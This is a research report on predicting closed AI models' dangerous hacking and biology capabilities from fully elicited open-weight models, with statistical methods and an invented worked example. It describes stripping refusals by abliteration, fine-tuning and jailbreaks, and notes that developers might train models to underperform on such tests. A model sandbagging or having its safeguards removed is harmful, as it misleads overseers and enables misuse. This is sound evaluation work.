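# Using open-weight AI models to predict the dangerous capabilities of closed models

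## What open-weight models offer to outside evaluators

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, especially help with biological weapons and hacking, and publish some of the results. They then cite those results as grounds for calling a model safe to release. A low score is hard for outsiders to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have done a poor job of bringing it out.

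Poor testing can change a model's score a great deal. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives examples of large differences due to test set-up. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, counting a single attempt per task. When it recalculated to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. METR, an independent evaluator, got 0.51 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of research tasks where Anthropic got 0.21, although Anthropic cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable. Neither test concerned weapons, but retries and better tools also help with hacking tasks.

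A limit on messages can distort a benchmark's results. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) re-ran a cybersecurity benchmark that scored a task as zero if the model used up its allotted messages, even when it had already passed some stages. The published scores therefore partly reflected whether models ran out of messages. Developers may also have little reason to seek higher scores. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that a company might want its system to look less capable on these tests, and could even train it to underperform.

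### Open models, closed models and elicitation

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's services, such as a chat page or a paid programming interface (API). Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run or modify the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the most capable have always been closed.

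Open-weight and closed models also differ in their safeguards. Developers of both usually train a model to decline harmful requests, which is a model-level safeguard. The developer of a closed model can add system-level safeguards, such as input and output filters, monitoring, and bans on abusive users, but nobody can impose these on a copy of an open-weight model running on someone else's machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that an open-weight model's refusal training is also fairly easy to undo, either by further training or by editing the model. This makes misuse harder to prevent, but it also allows evaluators to test the model thoroughly.

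Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability on a test. It can involve better prompts, extra tools, more computation or further training on similar tasks (fine-tuning). "Strong elicitation" here means elicitation that includes both removing refusals and fine-tuning the model for the tested domain. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls it a messy empirical question how close any of these methods gets to a model's maximum ability.

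### Two kinds of score

A dangerous-capability score is a model's result on a test of skills that could cause severe harm. ExploitBench, for example, tests hacking. It gives the model a known vulnerability in V8, the software that runs JavaScript inside the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The lowest levels involve reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and the highest is running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine.

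In biology, the Virology Capabilities Test consists of 322 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. This kind of troubleshooting is ordinary science, but it would also help someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* says that 57 virologists helped to write the test, many of them drawing on problems from their own experiments, so that the answers would be hard to look up. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, and by 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored about twice that.

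Ordinary benchmarks in mathematics, programming or general knowledge carry no such threat, and models rarely refuse them. A general-capability index combines many of these benchmarks into one score per model. A prominent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which its publisher, the research group Epoch AI, compares to an IQ test. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the overlapping results of many models, then places every model on a common scale. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

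Scores for general ability and dangerous capabilities tend to rise together, and evaluators need some such relationship to predict one from the other. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared many models and found that those with higher general ability also knew considerably more of the hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking material in a standard question set. The questions tested only knowledge, though, and developing a working exploit requires more than that.

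### The proposal in four steps

If general ability largely predicts dangerous ability, an outsider could estimate what a closed model should score and check the developer's figure against that estimate.

1. Choose open-weight models that span a wide range of general capability. A handful of models bunched near the top would give almost no information about the slope. Models that all fail the dangerous test, or all ace it, are of little use either.
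2. Elicit each one as fully as possible. Remove its refusals, fine-tune it for the tested domain, give it suitable tools and enough attempts, and record its best dangerous-capability score.
3. Fit a curve through the results, with general capability on the horizontal axis and the dangerous-capability score on the vertical. This is the calibration curve, and the next section gives the formulas.
4. Find the closed model's general-capability index, read off the score that the curve predicts there, and subtract the prediction from the score the developer reported. The difference is the residual.

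Suppose fully elicited open models with an index of 150 score around 40 per cent on a hacking test, and a developer reports that its new closed model, also at 150, scores 15 per cent. The residual is minus 25 points. An outsider could then ask the developer specifically about attempts, tools, refusals and time limits, instead of having only a general suspicion. A residual near zero would be mildly reassuring about the testing, but it wouldn't make the capability less dangerous.

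The second step matters most. If evaluators test the open models too weakly, the whole curve will be too low, and a closed model that its developer also tested weakly will fall right on it. The developer's weak testing, which the method is meant to detect, would then look adequate.

Developers' incentives also help the proposal. Developers like to report high general scores, which sell the product, but may prefer low scores on dangerous capabilities. If a company inflates its general scores and understates its dangerous-capability scores, both push the residual further below zero, where an outsider would notice. Epoch AI also reduces the effect of selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

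### Why use open-weight models

Outsiders could instead test the closed model itself through its public service, but refusals can hide what it is able to do. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on security tasks ranging from explaining a flaw to writing a working exploit. Five of the seven closed models succeeded on none of the riskier tasks because every such request was refused. Provider filters or automatic switches to a different model, rather than the models themselves, accounted for 99.5 per cent of the closed models' refusals. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 78 per cent of the safe tasks it accepted, so its zero on the risky ones is poor evidence of weak hacking ability. The three open-weight models rarely refused and succeeded on roughly 60 per cent of the risky tasks.

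*FUSE* (2026) tested twelve models on chemistry and biology and found silent filtering, where the service returns an empty answer instead of a visible refusal. The share of empty answers ranged from zero for some models to more than three quarters for others. An evaluator who marks empty answers as failures mistakes the filter's effect for a lack of capability.

A closed product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other parts, and outsiders cannot tell which of them produced a given result. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call this the credit assignment problem in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* An evaluator who has the weights can run the model alone.

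Repeatability is the other large gain. Developers update closed models, sometimes without notice, and eventually withdraw them. Michaelov and colleagues cite a benchmark on recognising prime numbers where results differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of the same OpenAI models. The two GPT-3.5 versions in that comparison are no longer available, so nobody can re-run them. A downloaded model doesn't change, so a second team can repeat the elicitation, try a better method and correct the model's point on the curve if the first team's elicitation fell short.

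Outside evaluators also don't need permission to test open-weight models. Closed models can require special access. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared models for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they tested the American closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, which is not possible with the public versions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the virology test, has run it on checkpoints of a model that was not yet on sale. A university group without such access can still build the curve, but it cannot establish on its own how the developer obtained the score used in step four. A later section discusses this limitation.

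Evaluators who have a model's weights may still lack the hardware to use them. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) had eight high-end processors and could not run their standard refusal-removal tools on their largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. They wrote a separate procedure for a compressed version and had to skip one of the two removal methods. The models nearest the frontier matter most for the prediction, but eliciting their capabilities is also likely to be the most expensive.

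### Where the curve could mislead

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the gap at about three months on general benchmarks, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts it at six to seven months on hacking. To predict the capabilities of the newest closed models, the evaluator therefore has to extend the curve past its last data point. Capabilities can differ greatly across a gap of a few months, as results from ExploitBench show. In July 2026, Kimi K3, then a leading Chinese model about to become open-weight, reached the top rung on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models reached it on about half. A curve for that rung fitted only to open models would have had no data points above zero.

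AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether future open models will repeat the recent jumps in closed ones. One of those jumps came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* places about seven months ahead of trend on an index of about 15 hacking benchmarks. This jump does not by itself show that the proposal would fail, because the trend is measured over time, whereas the calibration curve is plotted against general capability. If Mythos Preview's general capability also jumped, the model may simply be further along the same curve. The prediction would fail only if its hacking ability jumped more than its general capability did.

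Closed models might also follow a different curve, even where they overlap with open-weight models in general capability, because developers choose their own training data and methods. A model trained heavily on hacking tasks would sit above the curve for hacking. Some developers may also remove documents about biological weapons from the training data, a safeguard that Dombrowski and colleagues list alongside refusal training, and their models would then fall below the curve in that area. Both deviations would appear even if the testing were honest and thorough. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from a negative residual alone whether the elicitation was poor or the model lacks the skill.

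The general scores on the horizontal axis may also be inflated for open-weight models. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers tune these models harder for well-known benchmarks. Inflated scores would make the curve too low for closed models, so a weakly tested closed model could pass as normal. Evaluators have to measure whether a curve fitted on open models carries over to closed ones, which this report calls transfer.

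### What researchers have done so far

No published study appears to carry out all four steps with strong elicitation. The parts exist separately.

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI come closest. They took ten models from two open-weight families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, removed the models' refusals and measured their hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking. That covers the first step and half of the second. But they did not train the models to be better at the dangerous tasks or compare them with any closed model. They also plotted results against parameter count instead of a general-capability index, which is a poor substitute because a newer small model can outperform an older large one.

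*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing half of the second step. The OpenAI researchers trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models. They did this for only one model, which gives a single data point, not enough to draw a curve.

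Side-by-side comparisons of open and closed models are more common, though usually without strong elicitation. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* covers nineteen open-weight and seven closed models under the same conditions. AISI says that it did no special elicitation of the open models it tested and so probably underestimates them slightly.

There is also precedent for using a trend across models to check a test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) argued that fine-tuning would reveal abilities a model was trying to hide, unless the model's capabilities had first made a sudden, large jump. It suggested that the scaling trend within a family of models may offer some evidence that no such jump has happened. Epoch AI already fits a curve for each benchmark in its index, showing the expected score at each level of general capability. It fits those curves to scores from developers,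 leaderboards and its own runs, without first removing the open models' refusal behavior or training them for the task.

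## The statistical model: predicting a dangerous-capability score from general capability

Scores run from 0 to 100 per cent, so a straight line through raw scores would sooner or later predict an impossible one. Researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve instead, the logistic function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives about 73 and 2 gives about 88. The logit does the reverse, converting a score p into ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success. On a logit scale the S-curve becomes a straight line, which ordinary least squares can fit. Adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a score of 50 per cent by 23 points but a score of 95 per cent by only about 3.

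### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its scale, usually the amount of computation used to train it. Finding one normally requires training a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive, and the result holds only for that training recipe. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead fits scaling laws to models that other people have already released, so no new training is needed. The calibration curve is a simplified version of this method.

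They assumed three relations:

- A model's score on an ordinary benchmark is a weighted sum of a few underlying abilities: B = γ₁S₁ + γ₂S₂ + γ₃S₃.
- Each ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation: S = θ log C + ν. The values of θ and ν differ between model families, such as the Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.
- The score on a harder task follows an S-curve in the same abilities: Y = σ(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃).

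Only the relation between computation and ability differs between model families. Two models with the same abilities should therefore get the same score on the harder task, no matter who trained them or how much computation they used. The proposal depends on this assumption also holding for closed developers' models. If it does, an evaluator can predict a closed model's score from its ordinary benchmark results without knowing how much computation went into training it.

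To find the abilities, Ruan and colleagues collected benchmark scores for 77 open base models (models before any chat training) from 21 families. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most (the first component), then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, so they call it general capability. The other two give more weight to mathematical reasoning and programming.

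They tested the method by fitting it to 47 weaker models and predicting the scores of 30 stronger ones. It predicted scores well even on tasks where earlier researchers had seen abilities appear suddenly, and much better than training computation did. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024. When they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the curves still predicted scores well. This check is especially convincing because nobody could have adjusted the published curves to suit the new models.

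Their experiment with agents is closer to hacking. An agent takes actions over many rounds, for instance by running commands and reading the results. On two agent benchmarks, they set aside the top tenth of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one, GPT-4 on the other) and fitted the curve to the rest. The curve accurately predicted the scores of the models set aside, even though those scores were more than ten points above those of the models in the fit. Programming ability had a large weight in the prediction.

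So two closed models scored as weaker models' results suggested they would. But Ruan and colleagues split the models by score rather than by openness, so the experiment doesn't isolate transfer from open models to closed ones, and it produced only three predictions. They also tested the models with basic prompts and simple tools and left fine-tuning to future work, so their results can't show that the curve fits as well under strong elicitation.

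Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, which could lower the cost of the proposal's first step. The twelve came from choosing the combination of whole model families with the smallest expected prediction error. With a single index on the horizontal axis, that mostly means choosing models spread widely along it.

### How an index joins different tests

Principal component analysis works best when nearly every model has a score on nearly every benchmark. Recent models rarely do, because developers choose which benchmarks to report and old benchmarks become too easy to be worth running. Item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams, handles these missing scores.

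The simplest version appears in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is

p = σ(θ − δ)

A model facing a task at its own level succeeds half the time. The fitting procedure finds the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the observed results. CAISI used 15 benchmarks and 35 models for its overall scale, and set the units so that each 400-point increase in capability multiplies the odds of success by ten. It fitted hacking ability separately. It also used the method to estimate, from a subset of the tasks, that DeepSeek V4 Pro would score 32 per cent on a set of hacking challenges. This is a small prediction of a dangerous-capability score, but it relies on other hacking results rather than general ability. CAISI left all the models'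 refusal training in place, so its hacking scale does not measure strongly elicited ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and adds a slope:

expected score = σ(α[C − D])

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models well near its own difficulty but badly everywhere else.

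The index can combine different benchmarks because the sets of models tested on them overlap. Suppose one model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another on the medium one and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark link all three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks this way using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

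The benchmark scores alone don't determine the index's scale, because the predictions stay the same if you add ten to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets two models at 130 and 150, and the uncertainty range it gives for any other model is relative to those two. Epoch AI notes that new data can also shift a model's index slightly even if the model's own results haven't changed. Anyone fitting a calibration curve should therefore take all the index values from one version.

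The curve uses the same formula, with the dangerous-capability test treated as one more benchmark. The index supplies each model's C, and the evaluator estimates D and α from the elicited open models' scores on the test. The index should exclude this test, because otherwise the test would partly predict itself. This is easy for hacking because the general ECI contains almost no hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*.

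The curve needs adjusting for tests where the lowest expected score is above zero or the highest possible score is below 100 per cent. Random guessing earns about 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options, so the curve should start there. The maximum is lower when some tasks are impossible. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit 898 real vulnerabilities, but its creators think only 60 to 70 per cent of them permit the required attack, so Epoch AI treats 65 per cent as the maximum score.

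A single hacking test may also cover too narrow a range, in which case an evaluator can replace it on the vertical axis with an index of many such tests. Epoch AI has built one, the Cyber ECI, from 34 additional benchmarks. It puts its specialised indices on roughly the same scale as its general one, so a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. The five-point difference is a residual measured in index points. But the scaling makes every field advance at the same overall pace as general capability, so an evaluator can't use the Cyber ECI to tell whether hacking is improving faster than everything else. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, also have a hacking index but no general one, so an evaluator can't plot them.

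### How closely dangerous skills follow general ability

Hazardous knowledge correlates strongly with general capability. *Safetywashing* used the main component of twelve ordinary benchmarks as a capability score for 26 chat models. The score's rank correlation with hazardous knowledge was 87.5 per cent in biology, 86.0 in hacking and 81.1 in chemistry. For comparison, the paper cites a correlation of 81.5 per cent between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams. Refusals probably had little effect on the models' results, since Dombrowski and colleagues note that models rarely decline the questions.

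A rank correlation only measures whether two lists are in the same order, though, so it could be perfect even if predictions of the actual scores were poor. The models also ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and almost any two tests will rank the largest of these above the smallest. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* similarly notes that including models released years apart raises correlations, because they differ on nearly everything. An evaluator usually wants to compare models that are much more similar.

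Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) measured the prediction errors in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted 38 models by release date, fitted S-curves to the older ones and predicted the scores of the next group on six ordinary benchmarks. The typical error was about 7 percentage points when they predicted from the main component, 8 with ratings from a site where users vote for the better of two answers, 10 with training computation and 15 with release date. General capability is the best of these predictors, but because its typical error is 7 points, a residual of minus 10 is no cause for concern.

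Pimpale and colleagues then ran 17 models on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, with a simple set of tools. They forecast that well-elicited models would score 66 per cent by January 2026 and 90 per cent around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval for the 90 per cent score running from April 2026 to April 2029. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview essentially saturated the benchmark in April 2026, at the start of that interval. Pimpale and colleagues had predicted general capability from the date, and then hacking scores from general capability, so the early result doesn't show which step was wrong. They had warned that models trained to reason at length might beat their predictions.

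They fitted the second stage to all their models because they expected frontier models to follow the same relationship as the others, which is the assumption at issue here. They had few frontier models to check this against.

Ho and colleagues tested their index against a measure it doesn't include, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. The index explained 85 per cent of the variation in task length on a logarithmic scale. Single benchmarks with enough data typically explained 62 per cent, which is a good reason to use an index instead of a single benchmark.

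Some evidence supports an S-shaped curve for closed models too. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted an S-curve to frontier models' best scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and got much the same result as with a more flexible curve. But this fit used the frontier models' own data, with training computation on the horizontal axis, so it doesn't show whether the S-curve fitted to open models is in the right place for closed ones.

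### What a single index leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, slightly lower than the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removes the general dimension from the data and calls the main remaining pattern "Claudiness". If one developer's models have a recognisable profile, a curve fitted to other developers' models may consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate their scores.

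*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single capability number with four, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores much better than a one-number index. Hazardous biology and chemistry questions fell on the scientific axis, and long tasks such as software projects fell on the agentic one. This suggests that predicting scores on a biology quiz and a hacking test may require different measures of general capability.

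It is hard to get enough data to estimate several abilities separately. The Policy Lab had only 6 per cent of the possible scores, and repeated fits produced different axes until it added assumptions, such as that each new release in a product line probably improves on the last. A calibration curve is fitted to even less data. With five open models, a curve with four abilities and a constant would fit the scores perfectly and leave no scatter from which to estimate the error. One sensible compromise is to combine benchmarks that resemble the dangerous test into a single index, for example programming and agent tasks if the test is hacking.

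Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, criticises the method of Ruan and colleagues more fundamentally. He argues that its main component is largely a stand-in for model size, and that the method treats noisy benchmark scores as exact, so it fits the noise too. His alternative separates size, ability and measurement error, and was more accurate on benchmarks not used to fit it. The objection matters most if closed models reach a given index by a different route from open models, such as months of practice on programming tasks. A curve that mainly reflects the effect of size in open models may not describe those closed models.

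The scale of the ECI is another weakness. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals. This matters little within the range of the open models, where their dangerous-capability scores show how the test responds to the index. Beyond that range, the spacing of the index depends on how closed models perform on ordinary benchmarks, and hacking ability may not increase at the same rate.

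### A worked example

Suppose evaluators have strongly elicited five open models on a hacking test. All the numbers here are invented.

| General-capability index | 146 | 151 | 156 | 161 | 166 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited score | 12% | 20% | 27% | 42% | 50% |
| Score in logits | −1.99 | −1.39 | −0.99 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

A least-squares line through the logits is

logit(y) = 0.101 × (x − 165.3)

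The test therefore has a difficulty of 165.3 and a slope of 0.101. If a developer releases a closed model with an index of 174, the line predicts 0.101 × (174 − 165.3) = 0.88 logits, or a score of 70.6 per cent. If the developer reports a score of 55 per cent, the residual is about −16 percentage points, or −0.68 logits.

Whether that is suspicious depends on the prediction interval, the range in which a new model should fall 95 per cent of the time if it follows the same line. In logits, the interval extends above and below the prediction by

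t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

The scatter of the points around the line, s, is 0.093. The multiplier t is 3.18, because estimating a slope and a constant from five points leaves three degrees of freedom. The last term under the root grows with the distance between the closed model and the average open one, and here it is 18² / 250, or about 1.3. The interval therefore extends 0.47 logits either side of the prediction, from about 60 to 79 per cent. The reported score of 55 per cent is below that range, so the evaluators flag it.

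These invented points lie unusually close to their line. If s were 0.3 logits, the interval would run from 35 to 92 per cent and the shortfall would no longer be flagged. That much scatter is about six percentage points for a model near 70 per cent, which is comparable to the errors that Pimpale and colleagues found. Even with twenty models spaced evenly over the same range, it would give an interval of about 53 to 84 per cent. A real evaluator would need either a much larger shortfall or a much tighter relationship to draw a confident conclusion.

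The formula also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the most capable open model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared scaling laws fitted to independent samples of 128 training runs each. Even with that many runs, the laws agreed well near the data but diverged farther out, because small differences between the samples had larger effects there. Extrapolating from five points is far less reliable. The method therefore becomes less reliable as the gap between the best open and closed models widens, and evaluators should refit the line whenever a stronger open model appears.

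Errors in the inputs can matter as much as distance. The table below shows what three of them do to the same example.

| Situation | Expected score at 174 | 95% interval | Is 55% flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 71% | 60–79% | Yes |
| Weak elicitation lowered every open score by 0.5 logits | 59% | 48–70% | No |
| Open models' indices were 4 points too high, now corrected | 78% | 68–86% | Yes |
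| Closed models score 0.6 logits lower at equal capability | 57% | 45–68% | No |

If weak elicitation lowered the open models' scores by half a logit, their 50 per cent would become 38 per cent and their 12 per cent would become 8 per cent. The effect can be larger. On a software benchmark, Pimpale and colleagues got about 33 per cent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple tools, while the best public set-up reached 62 per cent with the same model, a difference of 1.2 logits.

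Inflated indices for open models, which a later section examines, also make the curve too low. Correcting for four points of inflation moves the open models left and raises the prediction at an index of 174 to about 78 per cent. A reported score of 65 passes the original test but fails the corrected one. Random error in the index also lowers predictions at the top end, because noise along the horizontal axis makes the fitted line too flat. All three errors lower the expected score and so make it easier for a weakly tested closed model to pass.

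### Related models are not independent data points

The interval formula treats every open model as independent evidence about how models in general behave, but many open models are related. They may be different sizes in one family, different fine-tunes of the same base model, or models trained on one another's answers. If a family's training data contained an unusual amount of security material, all its members will score above the line fitted to models in general. Their scores may still fall close to a line of their own, so the problem may not be visible in the scatter.

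Suppose each model family typically deviates by 0.2 logits from the average score at equal capability, and all five open models in the example belong to one family while the closed model belongs to another. The standard error of the prediction was 0.15 logits. Including the deviations of both families raises it to √(0.15² + 0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.32. The reported score, which was 4.6 standard errors below the prediction, is now a borderline 2.1 below. Adding five more open models from the same family would barely change this.

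*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark-based scaling law for leaving out systematic differences between model families, and offers a statistical model that includes them and gives uncertainty estimates. A simpler check is to leave out one family at a time, fit the curve to the others and measure how far its predictions are from the omitted family's scores. This requires a fair number of families, but the ten models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested came from only two, so they provide very little information about how much families differ.

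### The transfer offset

Closed models may differ from open ones in the same way that one family differs from another. To allow for this, add a term to the line:

logit(y) = a + bx + cz

Here z is 1 for a closed model and 0 for an open one. The constant c, called the transfer offset, is the systematic difference in dangerous-capability score, in logits, between closed and open models of equal general capability. Training closed models on filtered data would make c negative, and training them heavily on hacking tasks would make it positive.

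We cannot estimate c from open models, because z is 0 for all of them and the term disappears. The line fits equally well whether c is −0.6, 0 or +0.6, and adding more open models will not change this. If c is −0.6, the expected score for the closed model falls from 70.6 to about 57 per cent, and the reported 55 is not unusual.

Adding the closed model's own score doesn't solve the problem. If u is the developer's shortfall in elicitation and we ignore random error, the residual gives one equation, c − u = −0.68. An offset c of zero with a shortfall of 0.68 satisfies it, and so does an offset of −0.6 with a shortfall of 0.08. More scores from developers with the same testing habits would only improve the estimate of c − u. To separate c from u, evaluators need some closed models whose elicitation they have good reason to trust.

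A single offset for all closed models may also be too simple. Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores and found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The offset for hacking could therefore differ between developers, and it could also differ from the offset for biology.

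Evaluators can at least report how large an offset would bring a flagged score inside the interval. In the example, a c of about −0.21 is enough for the score of 55 per cent. Near 70 per cent, this offset amounts to between four and five points, so the flag is convincing only if closed models are known to match open ones more closely than that.

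## Experiments that remove refusals

Some tests score a refusal the same as a failed attempt. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on security work, the test software ends an attempt at a Cybench challenge as soon as it detects a refusal, and the attempt counts as a failure. A low score can therefore reflect a lack of skill, refusals, or a mix of the two.

Evaluators who record refusals can at least bound the score a model would get without them. If a model solves a share y of the tasks and refuses a share r, that score would lie between y, if it would have failed every refused task, and y + r, if it would have solved them all. A model that solves 20 per cent and refuses 40 per cent could thus score anything from 20 to 60 per cent. Dropping the refused tasks and computing y / (1 − r) gives 33 per cent, but that assumes the refused tasks are no harder than the others.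 The range from 20 to 60 per cent is 1.8 logits wide, nearly four times the margin of 0.47 logits on either side of the prediction in the worked example, so the score is too uncertain to use in a fit.

### Refusals depend on how a task is put

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 two kinds of hacking request. The model refused most of the 30 single questions, each of which clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It never refused during ten exploit-development tasks from ExploitBench, where the model works on a technical problem for up to 300 turns. UK AISI and CAISI similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations.

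DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's shorter hacking tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI got round this by repeating the refused tasks a few times. This works when refusals are partly random. If a model refuses 30 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, it will refuse five times in a row only about once in 400 tasks. Repeating a task doesn't help if the model always refuses it.

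Explicit questions about weapons are at the other extreme. Dombrowski and colleagues found that official Llama 3 models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of open-ended questions about biological weapons. But *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on hazardous biology prompts and found a gap of 90 percentage points between the best and worst at refusing. In a calibration curve, those differences in refusal training would look like differences in ability.

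Refusal rates can vary widely between tasks in the same benchmark. *ABC-Bench* (2026) has three biology tasks for agents, including one about getting DNA orders past suppliers' safety screening. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at that task, even though the prompt concealed its purpose. On a task about programming a laboratory robot, only GPT-5.4 ever refused. An average score across the tasks would mix ability on one with refusal on another.

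Changing the prompt is an unreliable way to deal with refusals. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) and kept the most effective one for each model. On the malicious hacking questions, the best jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's answers. An evaluator who relied on it could mistake the poorer answers for a lack of knowledge. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which used data from a cyber-defence competition, found that explicitly telling a model that the work was authorised did not reliably reduce refusals and might increase them.

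### Changing the model instead

Evaluators who have a model's weights can remove its refusals by training it further on examples of compliance or by abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress the internal signal associated with refusing.

Dombrowski and colleagues did both to most of their models. Compliance with dangerous questions rose from under 5 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology hardly changed, and ranged from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to 85 per cent for the largest. They took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so they got an answer even where the model would have refused.

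They then multiplied accuracy by compliance to estimate how much dangerous help a model would give. For nearly all the official models, the result stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, because the larger ones were more accurate but still refused. A calibration curve fitted to those results would be almost flat, so it would predict that a far more capable model is barely more dangerous. With refusals removed, the estimate rose with size. The estimate is rough because it combines compliance on one set of questions with accuracy on another, and nobody checked whether the answers to the dangerous questions were correct.

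Removing refusals seems possible for most open models, at least smaller ones. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine kinds of modification on 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters and made every one much more compliant, including five that other researchers had hardened against modification. How much refusal remains is less predictable. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that the same editing effort left newer releases with anywhere from 26 percentage points less refusal than their predecessors to 37 points more, depending on the models and the editing method. Evaluators therefore need to count refusals again after removal, and the range from y to y + r still applies to those that remain.

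### Do hacking scores rise?

If models rarely refuse technical hacking tasks, removing their refusals should make little difference to their scores. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) compared the official versions of two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, with abliterated versions published by third parties. It used CVE-Bench, where the model attacks real flaws in web applications, and CyberGym, where it must write an input that crashes a vulnerable program.

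| Model and test | Tasks | Solved by official version | Solved by abliterated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, CVE-Bench | 78 | 17 | 14 |
| DeepSeek, CyberGym | 120 | 17 | 19 |
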